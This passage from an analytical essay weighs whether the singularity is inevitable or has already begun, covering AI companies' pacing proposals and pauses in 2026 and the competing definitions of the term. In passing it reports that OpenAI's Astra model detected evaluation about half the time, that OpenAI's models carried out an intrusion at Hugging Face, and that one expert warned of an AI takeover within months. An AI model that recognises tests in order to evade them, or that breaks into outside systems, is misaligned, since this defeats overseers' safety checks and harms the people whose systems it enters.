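2. Returns to research stay high enough for progress to keep accelerating.
3. The gains spread from programming to most other abilities.
4. No disaster or shortage interrupts the process.
5. Nobody prevents it.

Someone who gives each of the five steps a probability of 80 percent, and treats them as independent, should give the conclusion a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. At 90 percent a step, it is 59 percent. Being 95 percent sure of the conclusion requires being about 99 percent sure of every step, and hardly anyone could defend that much confidence in the fifth.

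A proponent can reply that the steps are not independent, because several of them become more likely if AI research turns out to be easy for machines. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that conditions are favourable. Each step has a 95 percent chance if they are, and a 20 percent chance if they are not. The overall probability of each step is still 80 percent, but the chance of all five is now 62 percent, almost twice the original figure.

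Dependence between the steps can also lower their joint probability. Faster progress in AI research may frighten governments, which makes prevention more likely when the first three steps succeed. If exactly one of the five steps fails in every possible future, each step can have an 80 percent chance of success while the chance that all five succeed is zero. The joint probability can be at most 80 percent, because all five steps together can't be more likely to succeed than any one of them.

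The other reply is that machine learning, artificial evolution and brain emulation could each be a separate route to machines that surpass humans. If two routes were independent and each had a 33 percent chance of success, there would be a 55 percent chance that at least one succeeded. With three, the chance would be 70 percent. The routes are not really independent, because a war or a worldwide ban could block all of them. Still, having several routes makes prevention harder, because a limit on training large neural networks would not stop somebody from emulating a brain.

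The proponents' case also grows stronger over time, because prevention has to succeed every year against something that needs to happen only once. If a ban has a 5 percent chance of breaking down each year, it has only about an 8 percent chance of lasting fifty years. This is the best argument I know for eventual inevitability, and it supports Chalmers's doubt about indefinite prevention. But it depends on the risk staying constant. If the annual risk starts at 5 percent and halves every year, as inspectors gain experience and the ban becomes normal, the chance that it ever breaks down is only about 10 percent. The ban on human cloning looks more like this second case. For AI, better algorithms and cheaper chips would raise the risk, because breaking the ban would take fewer resources.

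### What companies tried in 2026

The companies' own statements in 2026 were less fatalistic than Vinge's. Anthropic's June essay, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, says that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable" but warns that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Favaro and Clark write that the future depends both on whether the technical trend continues and on what people choose to do if it does. They think the trend is unlikely to stall, so whether recursive self-improvement can be avoided depends mainly on people's choices.

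They say a meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. One company could pause alone immediately, but that would mainly change who was ahead.

A total of 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that the world lacked these tools. Mowshowitz, who reprints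 the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that they wanted the option of slowing down and did not call for a slowdown at that point. The letter is good evidence that many insiders wanted to be able to control the pace but did not think anyone could yet.

The AI Futures Project went further in the same month, proposing that the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years and check each other's compliance. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares parts of the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed.

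Altman said the July break-ins had already forced OpenAI to stop training its own model for a while. Rodriguez describes a pause of a few weeks in OpenAI's biggest training run, after the company found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers then found that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. They told OpenAI that they could not establish whether it was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions.

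In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), Amodei argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted it. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

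Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long the six-week pause in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate is only 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of the pause, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the pause, so they can start the later run with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

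Lifland expects more from rules about how companies use a finished model. Amodei proposed a law under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next ones. As an experiment, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait itself. The model gives these median delays:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
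|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period works better than delaying a training run because it interrupts the feedback loop with every new model. The estimates have wide margins of error, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even with those assumptions, the delay would be only months. Lifland thinks many years are needed to make the risks very small, and that a delay that long probably requires an agreement with China, because the American lead is much shorter.

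Outsiders can't check that the pretraining delay is real because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. Its author still believes the company moved something, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That may convince an investor, but in an assurance game the company's rivals need to be convinced.

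On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, perhaps measured by perplexity, and raise a limit only once they can show adequate safeguards. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But they call it imperative to continue building smarter AI, so the limits are meant to rise. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise uses "pacing" to mean influencing when AI above a given capability level arrives.

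These events show that companies can delay AI, at least by weeks and at some loss to themselves. They are weak evidence about whether anyone could stop it, because hardly anyone with the power to do so tried. Amodei rejects stopping, the employees asked only for tools, and OpenAI wants to continue under limits. Governments have taken small steps since September, including a hotline that the White House set up with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A much harder test would be a pause long enough to let a competitor take the lead. The closest any of these companies is known to have come is when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months.

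## Whether the singularity has already begun

While AI companies were debating whether to slow down, some of their leaders said the singularity had started. On 20 May 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He also described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal, according to Shivam. On 22 July, Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. He was replying to a post about recent advances in AI, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

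Three days later, Sam Altman of OpenAI said much the same on the podcast *Relentless*: "We are now, like, in the singularity." He added that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Musk repeated his claim the following week, reasoning that "AI is already superhuman at many things" (Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, 2026).

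Jack Clark of Anthropic made the most detailed case. On 17 October he told economists, bankers and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) prints the lecture. He was the only one of the four to define the word when he used it. He meant that AI drastically speeds up science and technology as a whole, until people struggle to keep up. Clark still writes in *Import AI 482* that the singularity "has already begun".

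### Clark's evidence

Clark relied on tests that were nearly impossible for AI when they were new. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many subjects, the best system scored 8 percent in January 2025 and 67.7 percent by the week of the lecture. On FrontierMath, a set of hard problems that professional mathematicians selected, the best score rose from 2 to 94 percent in about two years.

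His last example was TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished problems contributed by physicists around the world. GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties. When the organizers looked into its apparent mistakes, Astra's replies firmly rejected the experts' answers, and in several cases the experts then found subtle errors in their own calculations for problems they had written. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. This check was a little one-sided, because nobody had a reason to recheck an answer that Astra and the experts had both got wrong in the same way.

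Clark also argues that frontier science requires creativity, so a system that succeeds there should succeed in many other domains, including AI research. This inference is less well supported than the scores, because in all three tests people had already chosen questions with definite answers, and much of a scientist's creativity goes into choosing the question. The proofs of open conjectures are better evidence for his argument, though people had posed those problems too.

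His lecture mixes several senses of the word. Its title, "Inside the Event Horizon", refers to the idea that nobody can foresee what lies beyond the singularity, yet he makes forecasts in it. In one scenario, where AI can do a broad range of tasks by itself and businesses adopt it quickly, US GDP reaches $44 trillion by 2030. US GDP was roughly $30 trillion in 2025, so this would take growth of about 8 percent a year, or less after inflation. That would be astonishing for a rich country, but China averaged more than that for three decades, and people there could still plan for the future.

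### What the critics answered

Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's remark. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he didn't think the threshold had been reached and doubted that Altman did either. A month before the remark, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which would be a modest target if an intelligence explosion were already under way at the company. Yampolskiy, who had defended the singularity against Walsh in 2017, said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, said that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they seem to have comes from people, who choose their goals. The one who agreed with Altman was the writer James Barrat, who has been warning of the dangers of AI for years.

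Bostrom compared the moment to falling into a black hole. Somebody who glides over the event horizon can never return, but to that person "everything still seems the same as before", as The Week quotes him. He used the horizon to mean a point of no return, whereas Vinge used it to mean a limit on how far we can see into the future. If Bostrom is right that nobody can notice the crossing from inside, then the apparent normality of daily life is no evidence against a singularity, but Altman can't have noticed the crossing either.

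The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied within days in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complaining that, as far as he knew, "none of them has actually defined what they mean". He tried several definitions himself and found that AI met none of them. People had not merged with computers, an age of abundance had not arrived, and people could still switch the machines off. He thought Hassabis's "foothills" was a safer description.

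He was largely right about the missing definitions. Altman had come closest to giving one in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* (quoted in Maginative's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*). Altman wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit", along one smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth describes the curve in almost the same words but draws the opposite conclusion. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he says that an exponential curve looks the same from every point on it, so feeling that we are at a critical moment is no evidence that we are. Seth is right about the mathematics, because the level ten doublings from now is always 1,024 times the present one, whether "now" is 1990 or 2026. If progress follows such a curve,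 no date on it is special, including the one Altman meant when he said on the podcast, "This is the moment." A hyperbolic curve does have a special date, but Altman's essay doesn't describe such a curve.

The speakers had not defined the word, so journalists supplied different definitions for the same remark. ABC News defined the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself, and Quiroz-Gutierrez described it as AI surpassing humans. For The Week, it is the point at which people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself, and for Live Science, the point at which they can no longer predict its progress. The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026) defined it as the moment when AI gets better results than humans can. Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Haifa, told the newspaper that this might have happened, because models were solving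 mathematical problems that people can't. By November, a package of articles introduced by Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) had extended the subject to brain implants and conscious machines.

In 2026 the word "singularity" had no settled meaning, so people who agreed on the facts could still disagree about whether it had begun, depending on which definition they used.

### The same facts under four definitions

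| The singularity is | What would count | Evidence up to December 2026 | Has it begun? |
|---|---|---|---|
| much faster science and technology | results arriving several times as fast across most fields | a burst of results in mathematics, early signs elsewhere | yes in mathematics, not yet overall |
| a future nobody can forecast | good forecasters doing little better than guessing | wide disagreement about AI, ordinary forecasting elsewhere | undecidable as usually stated |
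| AI improving AI without people directing it | a system that develops its successor by itself | people still choose goals and check results | no |
| machines better than the best humans at virtually everything | a lead in nearly all of an agreed list of domains | large leads in some domains, large deficits in others | no |

**Faster science and technology.** Clark defines the singularity this way, but his test scores measure what AI can do, not how fast science moves. In mathematics, greater AI ability has led directly to faster progress, because a proof is finished once a person or machine has checked it. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on how quickly this happened. In 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one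 of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

The clearest cases of people failing to keep up with machines are also in mathematics. Clark suspects people may spend tens or hundreds of times as long understanding the machines' papers as the machines spent producing them.

In other fields, a discovery still has to pass through laboratories, clinical trials and factories. Clark himself warned the IMF that proposing many drugs is of little use if only a handful can be tested. Laboratory work does show signs of change. In one test he reports, AI agents designed heating experiments to measure a material's properties, using a simulator that sometimes left out real physics. When it did, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 gave reliable answers at their default settings. That skill is impressive, but it does not yet show that materials science is moving faster.

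After discussing tests, Clark said that people should expect science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years". One can therefore accept all his evidence and still think he announced the singularity somewhat early by his own definition.

**A future nobody can forecast.** Forecasts about AI differ enormously. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI Foundation board member Paul Christiano said after METR's November report on Anthropic that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. In July, Marcus had expected no singularity this decade. In the same month as Christiano's warning, investors bought Anthropic's newly listed shares for 17 percent more than the offer price, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). A share price is partly a forecast of profits many years ahead, so those investors evidently thought the future could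 still be estimated.

Disagreement about the future doesn't make it unpredictable, since some of these people may turn out to be right. To test this definition, one could ask good forecasters hundreds of questions about the coming year, on subjects from elections to energy prices, and compare their errors with those of earlier years. A common score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25, while a forecaster who always puts 80 percent on one answer and is right 80 percent of the time scores 0.16. If the best forecasters' scores rose towards 0.25 on ordinary questions, the horizon would be getting close.

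None of the people who declared or denied the singularity in July offered such a comparison, and without one the definition is too loose to apply. In Popular Science, Yampolskiy says AI changes so quickly that even experts like him no longer know the state of the art. But that is difficulty keeping up with the present, which specialists in large fields complained about long before AI.

Nobody in the dispute claimed that AI was already improving AI without people directing it. Axios points out that people still select research goals, validate results and oversee the computers used for training. In a 2025 essay, Altman described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" but said explicitly that this was different from an AI system updating its own code autonomously. The share of research that AI leads inside the companies has risen quickly since then, but people still supervise it.

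FrontierML, a benchmark that Clark describes, gives a rough idea of what is missing. Agents get 21 machine-learning tasks, and for each one they have a budget to spend on data and computing power to build the best model they can. With $10 a task, a human researcher raised the average score by 56 points, and Claude Opus 5.5, the best AI system, raised it by 45.4. With $200 a task, the researcher raised it by 66.1 points and Opus by 58.8. Even with twenty times the money, Opus did only slightly better than the researcher had done with $10. These are also small, well-defined projects, while running a laboratory includes deciding which projects to start.

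This definition becomes trivial if one drops the words "without people directing it", because the singularity would then have begun before the term existed. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint, and that in computing it is as old as compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine.

AI can correct physicists, but it isn't better than the best humans at virtually everything. Musk is right that it is superhuman at many things, though Seth told Live Science that being very good at even a large number of things is not enough. In October, Clark's newsletter covered a test of what people can infer from pictures and videos, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People scored 93.1 percent, and the best AI system, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 percent.

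In July, Marcus judged that AI could manage no more than two of the ten achievements listed in his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. The list includes writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after his count and is at least a serious candidate for a Nobel-calibre discovery, although a mathematician worked on it with Claude.

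Evidence that the singularity has not begun goes out of date quickly. Live Science's article on the July declarations cited a best score of 30.2 percent on the ARC-AGI test. About four months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with its adapted setup. Machines may soon pass the bookshelf test too, so a critic who relies on one such test will probably have to find another within a year.

### What the speakers still disagree about

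Several of the disputes come from differing definitions. Altman and Russell don't seem to disagree about how much research AI does at OpenAI. Altman calls the early part of a gradual process "the singularity", while Russell reserves the word for a later threshold. Hassabis's foothills and Bostrom's "first stirrings" of self-improvement are compatible descriptions of the same situation. Clark can also accept Yampolskiy's objection, because Clark says only that AI has begun to work at the frontier of science. In Popular Science, Yampolskiy describes the singularity as what happens "once machines take over the process of doing science and engineering".

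Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in March that AI had effectively reached general intelligence, but in the summer he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". These statements are consistent if general intelligence means matching people at many kinds of work and the singularity means runaway progress in AI.

Agrawal's objection doesn't bear on Good's loop. Even if AI systems want nothing, people could tell one to build a better successor and tell that successor to do the same. A chess program beats the best human players without wanting to win in any rich sense. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. AI doesn't meet this fifth definition, but Good's loop doesn't require it to.

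The dispute about control is partly about facts, which a definition can't settle. Both sides cited the July intrusion by OpenAI's models at the AI company Hugging Face. Barrat cited it as proof that AI had "slipped from our control", while Marcus described it as a drill that people had launched and could have contained. They may agree that OpenAI failed to control its models on that occasion, but they disagree about whether ordinary precautions would be enough as models become more capable.

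A definition also can't settle whether the feedback from AI to AI research will become strong enough to cause runaway progress. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that this feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. Patel expects models to improve at AI research as they did at mathematics, where they went from useless to extraordinary within a few years by persistently working through many easy opportunities. The analogy fits work that a computer can score quickly better than it fits large training runs.

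This disagreement also affects whether "begun" is the right word. The progress of 2026 is the beginning of an intelligence explosion only if an explosion follows, just as seismologists call a tremor a foreshock only after a larger earthquake has followed it. If the loop weakens in 2028, Altman and Musk will have mislabeled a few years of very fast progress. Seth thinks people will recognize a singularity only in hindsight, and he is probably right about Good's version.
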